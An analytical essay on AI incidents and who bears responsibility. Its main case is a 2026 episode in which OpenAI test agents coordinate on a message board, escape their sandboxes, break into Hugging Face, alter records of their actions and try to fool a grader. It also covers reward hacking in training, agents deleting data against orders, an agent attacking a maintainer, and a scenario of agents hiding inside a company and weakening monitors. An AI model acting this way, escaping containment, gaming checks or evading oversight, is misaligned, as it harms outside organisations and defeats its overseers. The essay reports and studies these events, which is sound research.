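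But people who fear losing control don't deny that bad behaviour has causes. They doubt that developers can foresee what training will produce, and the experiments support that doubt. Models rewarded for cheating on programming tests also pretended to be aligned. Training on documents meant to prevent harm made it worse, and training on documents about bad AI sometimes improved behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues write that after Claude 4, it wasn't clear at first what was causing the failures or which remedies would work outside the tests.

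A company can stop rewarding cheating without understanding all this, most directly by repairing the training tasks. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which cites Anthropic's coding experiment as a reason for concern, describes one developer's repairs. Some tasks gave the answer away, for instance by leaving a finished solution in a part of the sandbox the model could reach. Others had no problem statement, so an honest attempt had little chance of earning a reward. The developer had audited the tasks before training, but still made 305 fixes across 114 collections of tasks during training, as increasingly capable models tried to maximise their reward. When a developer discovers a loophole because a model has used it, the model may already have been rewarded for doing so.

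## The Hugging Face attack and the other intrusions of 2026

OpenAI's training had also rewarded some unintended shortcuts before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Both sides of the dispute cite the attack as evidence.

Most of what outsiders know about the attack comes from two reports published in August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines what the agents did and the reasons they gave. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

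### A hacking test with broken tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. Each task specifies a software flaw, and the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data using only that flaw. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow.

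About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI never intended to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer safeguards than the public version has.

Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox. The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but they all downloaded software from the same internal service, and agents began leaving messages for each other there.

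Some of the tasks can't be done as intended, because the named flaw doesn't give access to the data. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that this is true of 30–40% of the tasks. OpenAI's figure is lower, at 22%, because it counts the tasks for which no model had ever produced a correct answer (198 of 898). If the creators are right, at least 269 tasks can't be done as intended, so models must have produced correct answers to at least 71 of those by some other route.

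### Six weeks of warnings

On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents it couldn't open, because it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to get out through the shared service and failed. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note on the service asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet.

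OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this well before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report describes no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
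| 5 July | The service had failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | Took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | No new warning | Resumed the cyber tests |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Investigated, and stopped the tests on 20 July |

The responders on 27 June knew about the message board. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware that the board existed or that the messages were significant. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

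The staff's response on 5 and 6 July was sensible if the problem was a faulty server. They closed the gaps they had found and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But they then restarted the tests without removing the impossible tasks or cutting off the agents' access to a shared service. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again and then exploited a previously unknown flaw. People who fear losing control of AI predict this kind of search for the next gap.

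### The attack and its discovery

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task asked for ideas in a post on what became the main message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using it. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part, sending over 70,000 messages and files. The agents got past the isolation meant to contain them and altered some of the records of their actions.

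On 10 July, one of the agents found Hugging Face users' login credentials, which were already exposed on the public internet, and shared them on the board. The next day, agents used the credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to get in. Hundreds dropped other work to join, and about 700 eventually took part. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

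At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents probably shut them down, but don't know what. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

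OpenAI discovered its part in the attack only because of another attack. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. Activity on OpenAI's systems that day set off an alert, and on 20 July investigators connected that activity to the Hugging Face attack.

The attack was a loss of control in the ordinary sense. The agents went far outside what OpenAI had authorised, and OpenAI learned of the attack nine days after it began, when it was already over. It doesn't meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. Hugging Face locked the agents out, and OpenAI began shutting down the tests on the day it understood what had happened. But OpenAI had reported all work with that family of models shut down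 by 23 July, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

*'Warning shots' for AI*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, presents the case as evidence that people are losing control of AI agents. It also says the attack did no major damage to Hugging Face's systems or customers. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called it the first cyber attack by autonomous agents and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build defences.

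### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI describes the attack as reward hacking, in which agents tried to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. But Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task in the test. They held back from using this method because they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that an automated grader would examine the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They then put most of their effort into learning how the grader worked and how to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face because they hoped that records of other test runs there would contain clues.

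Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. About 60% were mainly trying to understand the grader, and about 30% wanted solutions or records of other attempts. The boundary between these motives was often unclear, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classification carefully.

The grader that the agents feared didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test. They could have earned a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had.

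The agents don't seem to have had an independent agenda, since most of the large projects on the board ultimately aimed at passing a test that OpenAI had set. But the case does fit the argument from instrumental convergence, because the agents pursued access, allies and control over the records as means to that end. The case also shows how a clear rule can fail. When told that only the intended method would count, many agents tried to make another method look like it.

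The agents' willingness to help each other is harder to explain by reward hacking. Some ran risky experiments that could ruin their own chances but might teach the others something about the grader. One agent with a lot of its budget left was reluctant to end its run for such an experiment. Other agents persuaded it to agree, whereas a system that only maximised its own score would have refused.

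These sacrifices were often smaller than they look, because many of the volunteers believed that the grader would fail them anyway. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks another part of the explanation is that they generalised from this to improvised channels. Investigating that explanation was outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' work.

### What the agents recognised

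The agents' written reasoning contains many statements that the attack was out of bounds. Wijk and colleagues checked a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Such text isn't reliable evidence of what drove the agent, but it rules out the simplest defence, that the agents had no information that Hugging Face was off limits.

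Ethical objections sometimes changed what an agent did. One agent refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. Two others were using a computer that agents had broken into when one proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset. The other vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied.

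None of the agents tried to tell a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others that they had nobody to report to. The second reason suggests an inexpensive experiment, which is to give agents a clearly marked way to report problems and see whether they use it.

How common the behaviour was depends on which agents one counts. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If that means 20,000 or more, at most 6% used the main board. But among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it. Most agents never encountered the situation, so the low overall figure is weak evidence of what they would have done.

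### Cotra's warning

Cotra began the investigation expecting that a few agents had escaped separately to steal answers. In a personal essay published soon after the report, she called the incident far more severe than any earlier public case, and perhaps the last clear warning people will get.

She notes that a typical case of reward hacking six months earlier involved one agent editing a test or opening a file of answers, while in July over a thousand agents worked on joint projects that continued after individual agents had finished. She thinks another jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She expects the most advanced agents to be capable of this within six months.

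The later steps are more speculative. The hidden agents might recruit newer models and weaken the systems that monitor them. If the company was also handing more of its work to AI, the agents could gain control of the development of future models, and eventually of governments and armies that depended on those models. She had this scenario in mind when she wrote that July felt more than halfway to a takeover.

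The attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July gives some support to the early part of this, since agents running on one model exploited what agents running on another had left behind. But the July agents aimed their deception almost entirely at the automated grader, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to avoid human detection. Cotra accepts this, but worries that agents with the same abilities could have hidden much better if they had been trying to deceive people.

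The agents were also less effective than one might expect from so many. They spent days on a check that didn't exist, made confident predictions that failed, and sometimes overwrote each other's work. They hadn't found a general way to fool the grader by the end of the period investigated. A hidden operation inside a company would have to be far more disciplined. Her forecast for the first step is at least specific enough to test, because the six months end around February 2027.

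### What OpenAI's training had rewarded

OpenAI reviewed its training records after the attack and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it, and earned a positive reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its tools had no setting for the time. It took control of its machine and changed the clock, which also earned a reward.

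OpenAI says it can be hard to decide what to penalise, because finding a shortcut is sometimes what a good engineer would do. During one of these runs, the rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

The security gap that OpenAI hadn't properly closed in May was also part of the environment in which the research model learned. OpenAI says the model trained while the first message board was active and agents could reach the internet through the shared service. By July the model's agents were quick to use message boards and to look for ways around obstacles.

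This strongly supports the design account, specifically an incentive failure in the model's training reward. It is less clear whether OpenAI's commercial incentives contributed. Persistence has commercial value, but neither report discusses deadlines, competitors or the cost of stopping the tests, so it would be a guess to say that commercial pressure made OpenAI restart them on 7 July.

### Would ordinary safeguards have stopped it?

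A Princeton report on "AI model hazards" attributes the failures to design and says the evidence does not show that the agents could not be controlled. Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that known methods would have prevented the attack is stronger, because it is true only if those methods work. Showing that they were untested would not be enough.

The Princeton claim is correct but incomplete. OpenAI was able to stop the tests when it finally decided to. It also blocked its research sandboxes from the shared service on 20 July and later removed the service, so the sandboxes could run without it. The tasks needed software packages, but staff could have copied the approved ones in beforehand. Staff could also have stopped the run on 27 June just by deciding to.

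OpenAI also makes three claims about its own safeguards:

- With the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products, its models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym can drop by a factor of more than 100.
- A second model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run the company checked.
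- The system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face.

The first two come from preliminary experiments, and no outsider has verified any of the three. OpenAI also knew what to look for by the time it ran these checks.

Even a hundredfold reduction in each agent's chance of escaping means less when a company runs so many agents. Suppose each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. A trial with 100 agents would have only a 1% chance of revealing the problem, but among 20,000 agents the chance that at least one escapes is 86%. If safeguards cut each agent's chance to one in a million, the chance of an escape among 20,000 agents falls to 2%, but over 50 batches of that size it rises to 63%. Once agents can share messages, an agent that finds a way out can also pass it on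 to all the others.

Monitoring helps only if someone acts on it. The people who received the alert of 27 June correctly traced it to the agents but let the test continue. OpenAI has since changed its rules for responding to alerts, which may matter more than improving the detector. Staff are now expected to pause any activity that triggers the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

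But some ordinary safeguards failed. Withdrawing credentials, blocking known routes and rebuilding a compromised server are standard responses to an intrusion, but agents were back on the internet within about two days of the rebuild. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasises that the models were working under reduced safeguards, which is true but doesn't explain why this repair failed. The company's technical report is more candid and says that no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust.

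Simple precautions would probably have prevented the July attack if they had included cutting off the shared service or stopping the tests, but repairing faults one at a time would not have. Cutting off access is harder in a company's ordinary work, because a coding agent that can't reach shared systems isn't much use to a customer.

### What the investigators could not examine

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI set the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of their evidence is from 7 July onwards. Their scope excluded the first warnings in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards and how the behaviour had arisen in training. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and couldn't check its claims.

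OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. One noted deletion concerns how the research model was trained and used. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They acknowledge considering whether a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and say this affected some judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

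There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to search and summarise it. They found that it made errors, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive.

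Several findings about the root cause are still missing:

- Nobody has shown that the rewards OpenAI found in its records caused the attack. That would require training a similar model without them and giving it the same test.
- Wijk and colleagues couldn't question the research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had locked it away after the incident.
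- OpenAI hasn't explained what the team that noticed the message board around 26 May did with that information.
- Neither report identifies who approved the restart on 7 July or what that person knew about the earlier warnings.

OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds to misbehaviour in training and tests. That review could fill some of these gaps, especially the last two, which are about people's decisions and can't be filled by studying the model.

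### The cases at Anthropic and the UK institute

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed intrusions by its own models and blamed misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

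If the misconfiguration left a way out, the ordinary safeguard would have been to check the settings before the tests began. That makes this case a clearer design failure than OpenAI's, where agents broke through barriers that staff had just repaired. But while correct settings would have protected the three organisations, they wouldn't have changed what the models tended to do once they could reach a real target.

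The UK AI Security Institute has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its cyber tests, in an incident involving 122 runs. Wijk and colleagues cite its report when they mention that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also improvised message boards. This makes it less likely that the boards came from a peculiarity of OpenAI's training. Keeping the runs properly separate would have prevented agents from sharing a board, whatever led them to look for one. The institute doesn't sell models, so competition for customers can't explain how it set up its tests, though competition may have influenced how the companies trained the models.

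## What collections of AI incidents show

The PocketOS deletion, the GPT-4o update and the attack on Hugging Face all made the news, and failures that make the news may not be typical. Several organisations collect reports of AI failures, which can be used as a rough check on each side's predictions. Those who blame design and incentives expect them to account for nearly all failures, while those who worry about loss of control expect it to account for only a small share so far.

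### How the databases gather and label cases

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, most of them taken from news reports. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. A system is implicated if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it, even if it wasn't the main cause. The editors record what their sources allege and don't rule on every claim.

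The rules exclude most errors that never get beyond a test or a private draft, and most failures that a built-in safeguard catches. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as a near harm, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually doesn't. The database is therefore a poor source of early signs of trouble inside AI companies. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which labels the database's incidents with the help of language models, classifies only 2% of them as occurring before deployment.

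Software does nearly all of this work for the OECD's monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles into events, about 1,000 of which concern AI on an average day. Two OpenAI models then sort these into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could) and unrelated news. Another model writes each entry's title, summary and labels. The OECD doesn't independently verify the articles.

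### Six ways that AI leads to harm

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) sorts the database's incidents into six categories by how the harm came about. The categories came from earlier work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Hoffmann works. Researchers there had traced the chain of events from the use of an AI system to the harm in more than 200 incidents. Because CSET hadn't chosen those incidents at random, Hoffmann then tried the categories on a random sample of 200.

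| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build a system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | Users do harm with a system that its developers didn't intend for that | Forum users clone celebrities' voices for hateful messages |
| Attack | Someone attacks the AI system itself | Users trick ChatGPT into giving instructions for crimes |
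| AI failure | The system makes errors, malfunctions or gives biased results | Faulty face recognition leads police to arrest the wrong person |
| Failure of human oversight | People who should catch the system's mistakes don't | Reviewers accept a flawed program's accusations of cheating |
| Integration harm | A working system has bad side effects in its setting | Scheduling software gives Starbucks staff unpredictable hours |

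AI failure was the most common mechanism, found in 89 of the 200 incidents. In 48 incidents, the mechanism was either harm by design or misuse, but Hoffmann couldn't tell which, because outsiders often don't know which model someone used. One incident can have several mechanisms.

Hoffmann concludes that most incidents were unintentional, but the analysis assumed that harm in borderline cases was unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise. MIT's labels classify about half of the database's incidents as intentional. The two analyses cover different sets of incidents, so they may not disagree, but the gap shows how much the results depend on the rule for doubtful cases.

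The database has at least 11 incidents of wrongful arrest after a faulty face-recognition match. Hoffmann describes an equally ordinary failure in more detail. A state programme in Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive, and many people lost hours although their health hadn't changed. They complained, but neither the agency nor the software's supplier found anything wrong until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the algorithm. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and had produced wrong results for more than 19% of the people in the programme.

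Like the Dutch benefits scandal, this was a design failure, not a loss of control. The agency had no way of finding out that it should stop using the algorithm.

Giving people the final say does not always help either. An English-language testing company used voice recognition to detect candidates who had sent someone else to take their test, and two staff members had to agree before it declared a result invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings. That rate alone should have made the staff suspicious of the software, but they declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the British government cancelled visas based on their decisions.

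Hoffmann's six mechanisms include neither loss of control nor commercial incentives, so the counts can't settle the dispute. A coding agent that broke written rules and deleted a database would count as an AI failure, just like the Arkansas algorithm. The figure of 89 in 200 therefore doesn't measure the share of failures that either account explains.

Hoffmann also argues that the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". Hoffmann supports this with examples involving simple systems, which establish that a system needn't be powerful to ruin someone's life. But Hoffmann didn't calculate a correlation, and the brief appeared before the agent incidents of 2026.

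### Agents that acted against instructions

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR began the list for its Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, and has kept adding to it. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection).

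Both were present in 25 of the cases. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all 44. It also thinks the agents were far from being able to keep an unauthorised operation running against a determined effort to shut it down. These judgements apply to the cases METR had collected, but in the July attack on Hugging Face, agents did alter some records of their actions.

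The 44 cases aren't a representative sample. METR took 18 from its own tests of what models can do, 21 from the documents that Anthropic publishes about new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the other two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as the blackmail scenario. It had found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and picked the most interesting after a quick review. If it had included them all, the catalogue would have had more than 126 cases, and the proportion involving deception might have been quite different.

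A much larger count comes from ordinary users. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searched the social network X for posts about AI misbehaving that included an image or a link to a conversation. The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

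The paper defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but it counts "scheming-related" incidents, which also include open disobedience. The total depends heavily on the minimum score an incident needs to be counted.

| Minimum score | What the score requires | Incidents that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence, but partial, minor or of some doubt | 698 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of something limited in scope | 182 |
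| 7 | Evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 30 |
| 8 | More severe or more clearly strategic behaviour | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious scheming | 0 |

To check the scoring, two human experts rated 52 posts. Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.70 between the two experts. So Claude applied the scoring rules about as well as a person would, though neither can tell from a screenshot everything that happened before it.

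The only incident to score 8 involved matplotlib, a widely used charting library. An agent submitted a code change, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". The agent's owner later released its standing instructions, which didn't appear to include any direction to do this. In another case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop. That is closer to a loss of control than the PocketOS deletion, where nobody tried to intervene while the agent was running.

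Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents. Most of the harm was minor or easy to repair, and the worst cases were hard to attribute to scheming.

### Why nobody can simply compare the totals

Press attention distorts the databases. Hoffmann suspects that dull side effects of working systems go unreported. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the same of technical mishaps with agents, and found that the AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of their cases. Both are probably right, since reporters have little reason to write about either kind of failure. X is biased differently because its users include many software developers and AI enthusiasts, who are more likely than most people to run coding agents and to post about what goes wrong.

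METR's catalogue depends on what companies disclose. Nearly half of its cases come from Anthropic's own documents, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's models behave worst, because a company that published nothing would contribute no public cases. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or failed to notice.

The labels often assume a cause. According to the AI Incident Database, one of the MIT labels records whether the entity responsible was a human, an AI or something else, which is the point in dispute. The AI-generated explanation in OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* describes OpenAI's models as "acting autonomously beyond their intended constraints". That is accurate, but it omits that many of the tasks were impossible and that staff had restarted the tests.

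The count of scheming-related incidents has the same problem. In one of its more harmful cases, Google's coding tool Antigravity wiped a user's whole drive, including years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the tool had misinterpreted an instruction to clear the cache, which would be an AI failure under Hoffmann's scheme. They acknowledge that telling scheming from malfunction may be the most fundamental difficulty with their data.

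Collections also differ in what they count as one incident. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry covering a study of 698 incidents. The OECD's entry on the Hugging Face attack also covers events at Meta and Anthropic. The AI Incident Database normally classifies a study that reports only a pattern as an "issue" rather than an incident, and would include individual cases from it only if they involved harm or near harm.

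The most serious gap is that the collections don't count how often AI is used. The AI Incident Database cites aviation as a model, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. No equivalent figure exists for AI agents. Monthly scheming-related incidents rose 4.9-fold over the study period, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. More talk about misbehaving AI therefore can't easily explain the whole increase. But several popular agents came out during those months, and people were probably using agents much more.

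Suppose, for illustration, that people ran 10 million agent sessions in the first month and 49 million in the last. The rate would be 6.5 incidents per million sessions in both months. If use had instead grown to 100 million sessions, the rate would have halved, to about 3.2. The 4.9-fold increase in incidents is compatible with agents getting worse, staying the same or getting better.

### Conclusions that don't depend on the totals

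Agents act against instructions in ordinary use, not only in contrived experiments. Even if most of the posts on X were exaggerated or mistaken, and only one in 20 of the 698 incidents were real, that would leave about 35. In the matplotlib case, both the agent's owner and the person it attacked have published accounts or documents. Summerfield and colleagues' reasonable complaint about artificial scenarios doesn't apply to these incidents.

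Agents breaking their instructions probably account for a minority of the harm in the AI Incident Database. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, around half of reported incidents now involve systems for generating video, voices or images. When people use these systems for fraud, the systems usually do what the user asked. The wrongful arrests and the Arkansas algorithm add to the harm that didn't come from agents breaking their instructions. The design account covers more of these cases, but partly because it is so broad. Almost any harmful product reflects somebody's decision to build or release it. Neither account covers much of the fraudster's role.

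These collections are therefore consistent with both sides' predictions about shares of incidents, so they are a weak test. Past incidents provide little evidence about a rare disaster that hasn't happened.

AI companies could supply some of the missing evidence. They know roughly how many sessions their agents run, and their monitoring systems flag at least some of the sessions in which an agent oversteps its instructions. If they published the total number of sessions and the number flagged each month, using the same definitions, outsiders could tell whether agents were becoming more or less likely to overstep their instructions.

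## How each description assigns responsibility

Even a complete count of incidents wouldn't establish who should be held responsible for them. Critics of the word "rogue" argue that it shifts blame from companies to the software. But a company can also play down a serious problem by calling it "user error" or a "misconfiguration".

### Why critics object to "rogue"

In *'Going rogue'*, Ahmed (2026) calls the phrase convenient for technology companies, because human responsibility seems to disappear if the public believes that agents act autonomously. He also quotes the AI researcher Kate Crawford on "accountability laundering", in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the end user can all say that nobody really knows yet who is responsible. Companies can shift responsibility this way without using the word "rogue". Four companies had a part in the PocketOS deletion,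 and each could blame another even if everyone called the agent a tool.

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) is more concerned with how officials investigate. It objects to "misaligned" too, and warns that inquiries which start from the model's behaviour risk "building the company's defense for it". The worry is reasonable, because if investigators ask why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company knows more than they do and can truthfully answer that the science is unsettled. They can get a more definite answer, in the form of a name and some records, by asking who restarted the tests on 7 July and what that person knew.

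Still, investigators who ignored the model's behaviour would miss part of what the company did. OpenAI's training had rewarded some of its models' cheating, and a tendency a company trains into its model, even by accident, is evidence about the company.

OpenAI's public statements do not go as far as blaming the agents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that agents without proper safeguards can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". That wording implies that OpenAI's staff did not direct the attack, but OpenAI was responsible for providing the missing safeguards.

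### Amazon's account of the Kiro outage

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a February 2026 Financial Times report that linked an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, to the company's own coding agent, Kiro. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro change a system in mid-December, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours.

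Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage had affected a single service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region. Amazon also told reporters that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that the same thing could happen with any developer tool, and that AI's involvement was a coincidence.

Amazon doesn't dispute that there was an outage, that an AI tool was involved or that the permissions were too broad. The claim that Kiro chose to delete the environment comes from the newspaper's unnamed sources, and Amazon doesn't address it in its published statement. The sources also described a second outage, involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon says this outage didn't affect AWS.

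Amazon is probably right about the permissions, which are the same kind of fault as the token at PocketOS. But "not AI" doesn't follow, because permissions limit what an agent can do without determining which of those things it does. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error, but points out that a person didn't. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but figures on how often engineers cause such outages with and without them would be more convincing.

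Calling the failure "user error" also makes a company's decision sound like one engineer's mistake. According to The Decoder's summary, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people using them and gave the tools the same permissions. AWS would normally require a second person's approval, but the engineers didn't need it. Amazon has since changed the process by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

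There may have been a commercial incentive too. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro, which the company also sells by subscription. No public evidence shows that this goal led the engineers to use Kiro for this job. The engineer worked for Amazon, which also owned the agent and the damaged system, so calling the outage user error mainly protects Kiro's reputation rather than shifting responsibility to another company.

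In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology. Her examples include the Three Mile Island accident and Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. In each case, she argues, public accounts concentrated on the operators' mistakes and paid less attention to the system that had put them in that position.

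Case studies can't establish how common this is, and the nearest person is sometimes the right one to blame. The lawyer who filed invented citations could have looked them up. A sensible test is whether the person had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm. Nobody at PocketOS had time to prevent it. OpenAI's on-call staff had time to stop the tests on 27 June, but an inquiry that ended with them wouldn't explain why the leaders responsible for such incidents knew nothing about the message board.

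### Whether wording changes who people blame

The complaints about "rogue" and "user error" both assume that wording affects blame. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar idea, inspired by a portrait made with AI that had sold at Christie's for $432,500. In the first study, people who saw AI as more humanlike also gave it more responsibility for a work of art. This was only a correlation, so the second study randomly assigned people to read about the software as either a tool or an agent.

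When the text described the AI as an agent, people assigned less responsibility to the artist who had used the software and more to the technologist who had developed it. This only partly supports the charge against "rogue", because some of the responsibility taken from the user went to the developer. When one company both develops and runs the agents, as OpenAI did in July, such a shift wouldn't relieve that company of responsibility. People may also assign credit for a painting differently from blame for a cyberattack.

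Petersen and Almor (2025) had people read about a system called "Dr. AI" that gives dangerous health advice. Readers with little experience of AI held the system more responsible when the text made it the agent than when the text described it as an instrument, but experienced readers did not. The statistical evidence is fairly weak, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the wording had no effect. Readers who blame the AI more don't necessarily blame its maker less, since people can hold both fully responsible.

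An older study, by Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), measured how the wording of an account affects how much people think someone should pay for damage. People read about a fire that began when a diner's napkin touched a candle in a restaurant. In one version, she toppled the candle and ignited the tablecloth. In the other, the candle toppled and the tablecloth ignited. Readers of the first version thought she should pay $935 on average, 36% more than the $689 average among readers of the second.

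No AI was involved, but the second version resembles how companies write about their own accidents. Amazon's statement that the issue "stemmed from a misconfigured role" leaves out who misconfigured it. "The AI went rogue" also leaves out the company, unlike "OpenAI lost control of its agents", though people often treat the two phrases as the same. When the company is the subject of the sentence, a reader will naturally ask how it lost control.

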